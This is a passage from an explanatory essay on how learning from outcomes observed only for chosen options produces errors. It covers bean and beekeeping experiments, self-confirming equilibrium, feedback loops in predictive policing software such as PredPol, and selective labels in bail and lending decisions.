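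Fazio and colleagues then changed how willing players were to take a chance. In one experiment, players received the instructions about gains or losses and also solved pencil mazes in which an animal was either looking for food or escaping a predator. Those given gains and food accepted 69% of the beans, and those given losses and predators accepted 56%. In another experiment, good beans were worth +10 and bad beans −2 for one group, and +2 and −10 for the other. The first group accepted 73% and the second 63%. In both experiments, the group that accepted more beans showed a smaller gap in what it learned, but the gap never closed.

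In the last experiment, each of 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some students were told that these beans were good and others that they were bad, and the note was sometimes wrong. By the fourth such bean, students who had been wrongly told the beans were good were avoiding them as much as students who had been correctly warned. Students who had been wrongly told the beans were bad mostly avoided them throughout, and in the final test they did far worse on these beans than any other group.

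A simulation suggests that the feedback rule is enough to produce this pattern, whatever players feel about losing. Fazio and colleagues describe a small neural network that learned the same beans. It made no mistakes when it received feedback on every bean. With feedback only on the beans it "ate", it recognised nearly all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones.

Sampling explains only part of these results, and people also seem to bring some pessimism of their own. In the second experiment, when an unfamiliar bean was exactly halfway between known good and known bad ones, players judged it bad about 57% of the time. Full feedback did not remove this tendency, and the simulated network did not show it once the researchers allowed for what it had learned.

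### Learning traps

Each bean in BeanFest always had the same effect, so players went wrong because they mixed up similar beans, not because of bad luck. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term *learning trap* for a false belief that stays stable even with extensive experience, and study one that arises when people attend to too few features.

The design is easiest to follow in an earlier version. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), 101 people played beekeepers who decided whether to harvest honey from each hive they visited. Of the 16 kinds of cartoon bee, only the 4 with a particular pair of features were dangerous. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents.

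Suppose the dangerous bees are the striped ones with double wings. After a couple of stings, a player may decide that stripes are the problem and avoid all striped bees. She won't be stung again, but she will never discover that half of the striped kinds are friendly. The table shows what a player earns under different rules when each kind of bee appears once.

| Rule | Hives harvested | Stings | Earnings |
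|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest everything | 16 | 4 | −16 cents |
| Avoid striped bees | 8 | 0 | 16 cents |
| Avoid striped bees with double wings | 12 | 0 | 24 cents |

After 64 hives, the players took a test without feedback. Those who had seen results only for the hives they harvested chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who had also seen what the other hives would have yielded. A one-feature rule matched 83% of the first group's choices on average and 74% of the second group's. It would match 75% of the choices of a player who used the true rule perfectly. The two groups' earnings on the test did not differ significantly, partly because a few players with full feedback harvested almost everything.

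Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the hives it chose, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on hives picked at random. The trap therefore came from which outcomes were missing rather than how many.

In the 2018 experiments, fewer than a quarter of the people who saw only their own results learned the two-feature rule, whereas most of those with full feedback did. Rich and Gureckis tried several changes that they expected to help, but people still fell into the trap. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), trapped learners watched a partner who used the best rule. This helped some of them, but most stayed trapped.

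The evidence is weaker for the simpler effect, in which a person has bad luck with one uncertain option and stops trying it. Rich and Gureckis (2015) note that researchers have found this effect surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. This may be because people know that they learn by trying things. In the bee game, players who could learn only by harvesting took more risks at the start than players with full feedback. In *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information* (2018), Rich and Gureckis also found that people consider how often they will meet an option again when deciding whether to explore it.

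### Can it be rational to stop?

The learner who quits as soon as her total falls below zero quits too early. Suppose she knows that the option gives either +3 or −1, and considers every probability of +3 equally likely. After one −1, she should estimate the chance of +3 at 1/3. Another try is then worth $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 - \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$ on average, so she should go on even if she cares only about the next outcome.

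Even a learner who plans perfectly can give up a good option. The economist Michael Rothschild proved this in 1974 for a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. Each customer's decision gives the shop information only about the price it is charging. Even if the shop sets prices to maximise its expected total profit, with later profits counting for less, it will eventually settle on one price, and with positive probability this will be the less profitable one. Two shops with identical customers can therefore end up charging different prices permanently.

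A simpler case shows why. Suppose the option is equally likely to be good or bad. A good option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, as before. A bad one pays +3 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, so its average is −0.6. The alternative pays 0. The learner discounts later payoffs by a factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per try.

Let $p$ be the probability she gives to the option being good. To see how much carrying on could be worth, imagine that someone will tell her the truth for free after one more try. If the option is good, she will keep it for ever, which is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If it is bad, she will lose 0.6 on that one try and leave. Without the free information she can't do better than this, so carrying on is worth at most

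$$10p - 0.6(1-p),$$

which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.057.

Each loss multiplies the odds that the option is good by $0.5/0.9$. Five losses in a row take $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.05, so by then she should stop. The alternative teaches her nothing about the option, so $p$ stays the same and she should never go back. But a good option starts with five losses one time in 32, so even a perfect planner abandons a good option at least 3% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same calculation doesn't require her to stop until the ninth loss in a row, so patience makes the mistake rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

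This learner thinks there is a 5% chance that she has left a good option. Her estimate is correct, since about 5 in every 100 people who quit such an option after five straight losses have left a good one. She stops because finding out would, on average, lose her more than it would gain her.

Gaël Le Mens and Jerker Denrell generalized this point in 2011. They showed that systematic errors can arise even in people who know how their sample came about and draw the right conclusions from it. Earlier explanations of biased judgement had often assumed that people take a lopsided sample at face value. Having to live with the results of what they sample, as a diner does and a paid restaurant inspector mostly does not, is enough for these errors to arise.

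Someone can reason perfectly and still make systematic errors. In the example, a learner who stops after five losses estimates that the option pays −0.52 on average. This estimate is about 1.5 too low for the 5 in 100 learners who have left a good option, and 0.08 too high for the other 95. The errors cancel out on average, but all the large ones are underestimates of good options.

Whether a particular person stopped too soon depends on what she could lose by trying again and how often she could use what she learned. In the bee game, a player who avoids all striped bees gives up 8 cents in each round of the 16 kinds, and there are only four rounds. One more sting would cost her 10 cents, so it isn't obvious that she should risk it.

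The students with the false note in BeanFest had more to gain. Tasting a bean could lose them 10 units of energy, but they would meet such beans 15 times, and a good one gave 10 units each time. If we ignore the upper limit on energy and assume that the beans were all alike, tasting one was worthwhile for anyone who thought there was more than a 1 in 16 chance that the note was wrong. Perhaps the students thought the chance was lower, since a second player had vouched for the note.

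*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* compares age groups on a task with a learning trap, where exploring could lead to losses. Preschool and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the task better. Exploring more could be a sensible policy for children, who have many years left to use what they learn.

Stopping may also destroy information that the learner already has. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model a decision maker who faces a series of related opportunities. Each acceptance makes her later judgements more precise, but a single rejection returns her information to its starting level, so if she stops and later reconsiders, she knows less than she did before she stopped.

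### Self-confirming equilibrium

So far, the learner has been missing a fixed fact, such as how often an option succeeds. Often, though, the learner doesn't know how another person would respond. Game theorists traditionally study such situations using *Nash equilibrium*, in which each person's strategy is the best reply to the others' actual strategies. A strategy includes plans for situations that never arise, so an equilibrium can depend on what someone would have done in them.

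In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed a weaker concept, *self-confirming equilibrium*, for people who know only what they have learned from play. Write $\sigma_i$ for person $i$'s strategy, $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $\hat\sigma_{-i}$ for what $i$ believes the others' strategies to be. In its simplest form, the definition has two conditions for each person:

$$\sigma_i \text{ maximises } u_i(\,\cdot\,,\hat\sigma_{-i}), \qquad \hat\sigma_{-i}(h) = \sigma_{-i}(h) \text{ at every decision point } h \text{ that play reaches.}$$

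Here $u_i$ is the person's expected payoff. In words, everyone does what is best given their beliefs, which are right about everything that play reveals but may be wrong about the rest.

Suppose an employee would like to work from home on Fridays. If she asks and her manager agrees, she gains 2. If he refuses, she loses 1 from the awkwardness. If she doesn't ask, nothing changes. He would in fact agree, but she puts the chance at 20%. Her expected gain from asking is $0.2 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.4$, so she doesn't ask, and each week goes as she expected. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because she would ask if she knew his strategy.

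In a second office, the manager really would refuse. There, the employee's silence is part of a Nash equilibrium. Since she never asks, he loses nothing by planning to refuse. A record of who asked for what would be the same in both offices, like the courier's log in the two towns. The employee's beliefs only have to be correct at the decision points that play reaches, which correspond to the support of the collection distribution. Institutions can get into a similar position, for instance when a police force sends its patrols wherever its own records show crime.

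With three or more people, self-confirming equilibrium can also lead to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces. Two people may hold contradictory beliefs about what a third would do, and both may act so that the third never has to choose. At least one of them is wrong, but neither sees evidence of it.

In a companion paper, Fudenberg and Levine asked when people would experiment enough to correct such beliefs. They modelled large populations whose members live for a limited time and learn as they play. If lives are long, behaviour settles close to a self-confirming equilibrium. It gets close to a Nash equilibrium only if people are also patient enough to risk a worse result now for the chance of better ones later.

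## Police patrols that produce their own crime records

Police learn about some crimes from residents' reports and about others when officers come across them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls these *reported* and *discovered* incidents. Someone whose car is stolen will probably phone the police wherever the nearest patrol is, but an officer can only discover a drug sale in a street she is watching. If a force plans tomorrow's patrols from its log of incidents, each discovery makes officers more likely to return to the same place and discover another. This differs from the hot stove effect, in which a bad result keeps the learner away.

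Many forces have planned patrols with software. According to the news outlet The Markup (2021), one of the first and reportedly most widely used programs was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. It estimates the rate of incidents in area $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}.$$

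Here $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier incidents there. Each incident raises the estimate by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The formula comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to this analogy, that seismographs are everywhere and detect earthquakes wherever they happen, while police officers cover a city much less evenly.

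### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each incident logged in A and a black ball for each one logged in B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. She adds another ball of the same colour only if she discovers a crime there.

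The assumptions are generous to the police. The officer searches equally hard in both districts and discovers crimes at each district's true rate. The aim is to match each district's share of patrols to its share of crime. For now, residents report no crimes.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both districts. If a fraction $p$ of the balls are red, the next ball to go in is red with probability $p$, because the crime rate is the same on both sides and cancels out. With $N$ balls in the urn, the expected share of red after that addition is

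$$\frac{pN + p}{N+1} = p.$$

So the share has no tendency to move towards one half or any other value. It drifts at random, but by less and less, since one extra ball changes the share more among ten than among a thousand, and eventually it settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that its final value is a random draw from the Beta distribution $\text{Beta}(n_r, n_b)$, whose density at $x$ is proportional to $x^{n_r-1}(1-x)^{n_b-1}$, where $n_r$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of red and black balls at the start.

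If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Half of all cities that follow this model would therefore end up sending at least three quarters of their patrols to one of two identical districts. If the urn starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the final share of red will almost certainly be within a few points of its starting value of 62%. A long history makes the outcome more predictable but no more accurate, since the districts are identical and the correct share is still 50%.

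More data doesn't help, because the colour of each new ball depends on where the officer goes, which in turn depends on the balls already there. An officer who tossed a fair coin every morning to choose a district would, over time, log about as many crimes in A as in B, so the log would reflect that the districts are alike.

### Crime rates of 10% and 11%

Now suppose that a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. The right split would be 10 to 11, or 47.6% of patrols to A and 52.4% to B. With a fraction $p$ of patrols going to A, the next ball is red with probability

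$$\frac{0.10\,p}{0.10\,p + 0.11\,(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is 50%, the result is 47.6%. Once the share of red has fallen to 47.6%, the result is 45.2%. The result is below $p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the share of red keeps falling toward zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every patrol goes to B in the limit. The extra crime in B counts twice, because each visit finds more crime and B gets more visits.

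However, the urn may take a very long time to approach its limit. If we ignore chance, the number of black balls grows as the 1.1th power of the number of red ones. Starting from ten of each, the urn would need 10,240 red balls and 20,480 black ones before B got two thirds of the patrols. At one visit a day, that would take nearly 800 years.

Patrols concentrate faster in the neighbourhood with more crime when the difference in crime is larger. They also do so when the log drops old incidents, because each new incident then keeps its influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each logged incident a 1% chance of being dropped per round. Over 1,000 days, the share of patrols going to the neighbourhood with more crime approached 100%, when the right share, in proportion to crime, was 56.7%.

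### What residents' reports change

Residents can report crimes in both districts every day, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues therefore give reported incidents a weight $w_r$ in the log and discovered incidents a weight $w_d$, with $w_r + w_d = 1$. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the rates of reporting, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ the rates at which a visiting officer discovers crime. When B has the higher discovery rate, the share of patrols going to A tends to

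$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \kappa\lambda^*}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r(r_A + r_B)}{w_d(d_B - d_A)}, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{r_A}{r_A + r_B}.$$

$\lambda^*$ is A's share of the reports, which is the right answer if residents report crime at its true rate. $\kappa$ is the weight of all reports relative to the weighted difference in discoveries. Without reports, $\kappa$ and $x^*$ are both 0, as before. As $\kappa$ grows, $x^*$ approaches $\lambda^*$. With rates of 10% and 11%, the formula gives these results.

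| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols going to B in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% (correct) | 52% |

Even a few reports prevent the complete runaway, because they keep A in the log, but they don't remove the error. If the police began with the correct split of 47.6 to 52.4, discoveries would still arrive in the ratio 45.2 to 54.8 and shift the patrols towards B. The reports partly offset this shift, so the patrols settle between the correct split and the complete runaway.

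The practical effect depends on how much of the log comes from officers. With equal weights, the two Oakland neighbourhoods would end up at about 60% instead of 56.7%, which is an error but hardly a runaway feedback loop.

The calculation also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) cites US Bureau of Justice Statistics figures showing that victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims of violent crime were less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims. Suppose two districts have equally many crimes, but residents report 60% of them in one and 40% in the other. A force that relied only on reports would send 60% of its patrols to the first district, so the split would be wrong even without feedback.

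### A good forecast of the log

Suppose again that a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in either district, and that the officer goes to A on 90% of days and to B on the rest. On a given day, the chance that a discovery enters the log is then 9% for A and 1% for B. A model that forecasts those figures is right about the log, and a test on held-out days would confirm it. A second model forecasts 10% for both districts, which is the true rate per visit. Its expected squared error, summed over the two districts, is 0.100 a day, compared with 0.092 for the first model.

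So validation loss favours the first model, but anyone who reads its forecasts as crime rates will think A has nine times as much crime as B. Lum and Isaac (2016) conclude in *To predict and serve?* that software trained on police records "is predicting future policing, not future crime."

The force could find the mistake if it also recorded its patrols, because nine discoveries in 90 visits is the same rate as one in 10. Crimes in B on days without a patrol go unrecorded, but as long as officers sometimes visit B, the force can use those visits to estimate the rate on other days. If officers never go there, it can't calculate a rate for B because it has zero discoveries in zero visits.

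### Correcting the input

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that has the same effect as this division. When an officer discovers a crime, the police keep the record only with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of patrols. In the example, over 1,000 days, officers visit A 900 times and discover 90 crimes, and the police keep 10% of those records, or 9. Officers visit B 100 times and discover 10 crimes, and the police keep 90% of those records, also 9.

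In general, new balls for A and B now arrive at the rates

$$p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p,$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates. The factor $p(1-p)$ is common to both, so the balls arrive in proportion to crime, however the police divided their patrols. Survey statisticians do something similar with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each record by the inverse of its chance of selection. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so the police keep all of them.

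The correction changes only the data that go into a program, so it can work with software that the police cannot alter. Ensign and colleagues tested it on the PredPol algorithm in simulated patrols of Oakland. They paired the neighbourhood that had the most recorded incidents first with the one in second place, and then with one chosen at random. Each simulation covered a year, with the algorithm retrained daily on the previous 180 days, and was repeated 300 times. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right values. With it, they fluctuated around the correct values, 56.7% for the first pair and 61.0% for the second. When residents' reports were added to the data, the shares were still wrong without the correction and about right with it.

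In these simulations, officers discovered crime at its true rate, as the correction requires. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail otherwise. If real officers search more people per hour in one district than in the other, discarding records by patrol share leaves that difference in the data. The correction also becomes slow when patrols are very uneven, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero and it keeps few records.

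### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac wanted to know how far police records differ from actual crime. For most crimes they had nothing to compare the records with, so they chose drug use, which public health surveys also measure. They estimated how many people used drugs in each part of Oakland by combining a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched the city's demographics.

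By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly, with most of the variation due to population density. But in the police records, neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, with largely non-white and low-income residents, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. This part of the study involved no feedback, so the algorithm was reproducing a pattern already in the records.

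To simulate the feedback, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and included the additional crimes in the next day's data. The gap between the predicted rates for targeted and other areas then grew much larger than with the original data. The 20% is an assumption about what officers would find, not a measurement from Oakland.

Critics replied that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and used crime reports instead of arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers answer that their data were also crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. They also point out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey. Even if the records began as a fair sample of crime, the extra crimes police discovered in the targeted places would make them unrepresentative.

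### The vendor's reply and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company used crimes reported by victims, such as burglaries and car thefts. In the urn model, this would make $w_d$ close to zero, so it is a serious answer to the runaway result, but it doesn't address the concern about who reports crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) make this point about vendors' evidence in general, which neither shows nor is offered to show that victims' reports are free from bias.

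Customers also may not have used the software as MacDonald described. Experts and police told The Markup that the automatic feeds of crime reports included incidents recorded by officers. The company advised against predicting drug crimes, but four police agencies used the software to predict them between 2018 and 2021. One of them, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions.

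The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and were free to patrol them when they had time. On some days an algorithm had chosen the boxes and on others a police analyst had, and the officers did not know which. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, later examined who was arrested. (Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders of PredPol.)

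The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were also about the same, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst | Arrests in boxes, algorithm | Arrests per recorded crime, analyst | Arrests per recorded crime, algorithm |
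|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase in arrests to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes, because arrests per recorded crime stayed the same or fell. This explanation is plausible for crimes that victims report. But the crime count also comes from police records, so the ratio would not show an increase in arrests if recorded crime rose in proportion.

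The trial chose at random which map officers got, so it is good evidence about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst with this algorithm. It is much weaker evidence about feedback, which works through the log over months. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so if one day's patrols distorted the log, they could have affected both later maps. The trial also doesn't show that the arrests were fair to begin with, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They add that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that leave more to officers' discretion.

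The trial's effect on crime is also uncertain. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, describes a 7.4% reduction compared with analysts' patrols. But Brantingham and colleagues report that 7.4% was the drop associated with the algorithm's patrols at the average patrol time. The figure for the analysts' patrols was 3.5%, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

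Biased records can lead to fewer patrols as well as more. In Brantingham's *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, the direction depends on whether the police are dealing with victims or suspects. The forecast will understate the risk in a group's neighbourhood if officers take victims from that group less seriously and log burglaries against them as vandalism, and will overstate it if officers exaggerate offences by suspects from the group.

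### What happened in cities that used the software

The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions made for 38 US police agencies between 2018 and 2021. In all 11 places that supplied suitable arrest data, the most heavily targeted areas already had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. This is consistent with an urn model whose starting balls reflect past policing, but it would also happen if those areas had more crime.

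The Markup found that the predictions had no measurable effect on arrests. Arrests in predicted areas were as frequent on days with a prediction as on days without one. Officers may often have ignored the forecasts. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show officers responding to less than 2% of predictions, though the records may be incomplete. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), officials there said they had never used the system to direct patrols. In the urn model, the officer always goes to the area drawn. If real officers don't follow the forecast, the software cannot start a loop, although their own habits still can.

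To observe the loop directly, researchers would need to know where officers went, how long they stayed and which incidents they found there. Almost no agency released this information. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that, because the company claimed patrols deter crime, when an officer visits a predicted location and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented the crime. The data from these cities therefore neither demonstrate the runaway effect nor rule it out. Newer evidence for the effect also comes from simulation. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, patrols were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

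The software has become less popular than police chiefs once expected. In a 2014 survey of US police departments, cited in Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38% said they already used predictive policing and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years. Oakland budgeted $158,400 for PredPol but cancelled after an internal committee found no credible evidence that it reduced crime, as Lum and Isaac recount in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and by October 2023 it was shutting down and its customers were moving to SoundThinking. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had owned a competing program, HunchLab, since 2018.

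Police forecasts of where crime will happen have continued since the end of PredPol. In July 2026, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still counted such forecasting among the most debated policing strategies in the United States. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police as a deployed example, and warns of feedback when such systems learn from offences that officers discover through stop and search.

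## Bail, loans and medical tests: outcomes recorded only for those selected

A bank keeps the applications of people it turns down but lacks their outcomes, or "labels". Records with selective labels like these look more complete than those of a police force that never patrols a street, which has no record of what its officers would have found there. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies how to evaluate predictive programs on records with selective labels. One of its examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for her hearing only if a judge releases her.

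The judge chose whom to release, so the people with known outcomes are not a random sample. This makes it hard to tell whether a program would decide better than the judge, because the program would release some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

### A default rate between 3% and 43%

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 30 of those borrowers (5%) default. If the lender had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 3% (30 in 1,000), if all 400 rejected applicants had repaid, to 43% (430 in 1,000), if they had all defaulted.

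The economist Charles Manski developed this way of reasoning into a general method. One works out what the data establish, and then lets the missing outcomes take every possible value. Write $D=1$ if the lender approves an applicant and $Y=1$ if she defaults, or would default if approved. Then

$$P(D{=}1)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}1) \;\le\; P(Y{=}1) \;\le\; P(D{=}1)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}1) + P(D{=}0).$$

The two ends of the range differ by $P(D{=}0)$, the share of applicants the lender rejected, which is 40 percentage points here. It would still be 40 points if the lender had approved 60,000 people out of 100,000. A held-out sample of approved loans can confirm the 5%, but it can't narrow the range. Similarly, if a model classifies 95% of held-out approved loans correctly, its accuracy on all applicants could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

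Few lenders would find either extreme plausible. If the lender assumes that rejected applicants would default between one and four times as often as approved ones, the overall rate must lie between 5% and 11%. This range is much more useful, but the factor of four comes from the lender's judgement rather than the loan data.

### What the loan officer knew

The lender might try to fill the gap by comparing rejected applicants with approved ones who have the same recorded features. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and a loan officer phones each of them. She learns that half have secure jobs and half expect to lose theirs, but the form has no box for this. She approves the 50 with secure jobs, and 2 of them default. She rejects the other 50, of whom 20 would have defaulted.

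Because she approved half of the applicants with these records, the standard correction counts each approved loan twice. It estimates 4 defaults among the 100 applicants, but the true number is 22. A more sophisticated model trained on the same data would make the same mistake, because only 4% of the people with these features default in that data.

For applicants with recorded features $x$, the full default rate is

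$$P(Y{=}1 \mid x) = P(D{=}1 \mid x)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid x, D{=}1) + P(D{=}0 \mid x)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid x, D{=}0).$$

Nobody observes the last probability, so reweighting replaces it with the one for approved applicants. This substitution is correct if, among people with the same records, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. Statisticians call this assumption *ignorability*. The density-ratio bound also requires this assumption, so the bound fails here too, even though the ratio is only 2.

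The same thing happens in medicine when a doctor orders a test because a patient looks ill or is in obvious pain, but nobody records those signs. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations of them. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when the decision maker sees more than the records contain, the data may determine only a range for an algorithm's performance.

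Even if the records contain everything the lender knew, reweighting can't help with the kinds of applicants the lender never approves. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), such gaps are to be expected because experts always reject the most obvious cases.

### Strict and lenient judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried to get around this problem using New York City court cases heard between 2008 and 2013, in which judges decided whether to jail defendants before trial or release them. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not come back to court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from information the judge had at the hearing, such as the current charge and earlier offences. They left out race, ethnicity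 and gender.

The algorithm could learn only from defendants whom judges had released. The researchers could compare it with the judges because cases were assigned almost at random and some judges released many more people than others. If a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants, the lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of people the strict judge would have jailed.

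The method for using these outcomes is called *contraction*, because it starts with everyone a lenient judge released and shrinks that group. Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 cases. The lenient judge jails 100 people and the strict judge jails 200. The comparison then has four steps.

1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released. The court knows whether each of them came back.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
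3. Move the 100 with the highest predicted risk from "released" to "jailed", so that the total jailed is 200, as it is for the strict judge.
4. Count the missed hearings among the remaining 800 and compare this number with the strict judge's.

In this invented example, 90 of the 900 missed a hearing, including 30 of the 100 whom the algorithm would jail.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge, then algorithm |
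|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Released | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Missed a hearing | 90 | 72 | 60 |

Jailing another 100 people prevents 18 missed hearings if the strict judge chooses them and 30 if the algorithm does. The calculation uses only outcomes that the court observed. It works regardless of what either judge noticed in the courtroom but didn't record, which is why Lakkaraju and colleagues recommend contraction when decision makers use unrecorded information. They tested the method on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance.

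Contraction assumes that the two judges' defendants differ only by chance. If the lenient judge worked mostly on days when the police brought in minor cases, we could learn little about the strict judge's defendants from her 900 releases. The comparison also requires enough cases per judge, and judges who differ enough in leniency.

The last column of the table describes a combination in which the lenient judge decides first and the algorithm then jails more people. Suppose that the algorithm on its own would release 40 of the 100 people she jailed and jail 140 of the 900 she released. If 50 of the remaining 760 missed a hearing, the algorithm's total would be between 50 and 90, depending on how many of those 40 people would have missed theirs. We can't tell from the records whether that total would be better or worse than the strict judge's 72.

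### How much random assignment can settle

The lenient judge's cases also imply that if the court released everyone, between 90 and 190 people in 1,000 would miss a hearing. The strict judge's cases alone give a range of 72 to 272. Since the two groups of defendants are alike, both ranges must contain the true number, so the court can use the narrower one. If a judge released 990 of 1,000 people, the range would be only 10 wide.

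Extrapolating from the two judges may well underestimate how many hearings would be missed if everyone were released. The lenient judge releases 100 more people than the strict one, and 18 more hearings are missed. If releasing the last 100 people also added 18, the total would be 108. But even the lenient judge jailed these people, so they may well be riskier than the 100 whom only the strict judge jailed.

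*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier uses of differences between decision makers as largely heuristic, and restates them in terms of an *instrumental variable*. Here, that is something that changes who is released but is unrelated to the defendants' unrecorded characteristics, such as random assignment to judges. The paper then examines when the observed data determine a model's error for everyone, including people whose outcomes were not recorded. D'Amour's commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving on such heuristics, and with testing their methods in a real criminal justice setting.

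### What the bail study found

Kleinberg and colleagues report large possible gains. In one simulation, the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges had, and crime fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could keep crime at the same level and jail up to 41.9% fewer people. (In these headline figures, "crime" means failing to return to court.)

Contraction alone cannot produce these two figures. An algorithm that ranks all defendants afresh will release some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers estimated the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. They then checked how the gains would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested. Contraction supports the narrower claim that the algorithm is better than strict judges at choosing whom else to jail. Estimates of how many people a court could safely release also depend on outcomes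 that nobody observed.

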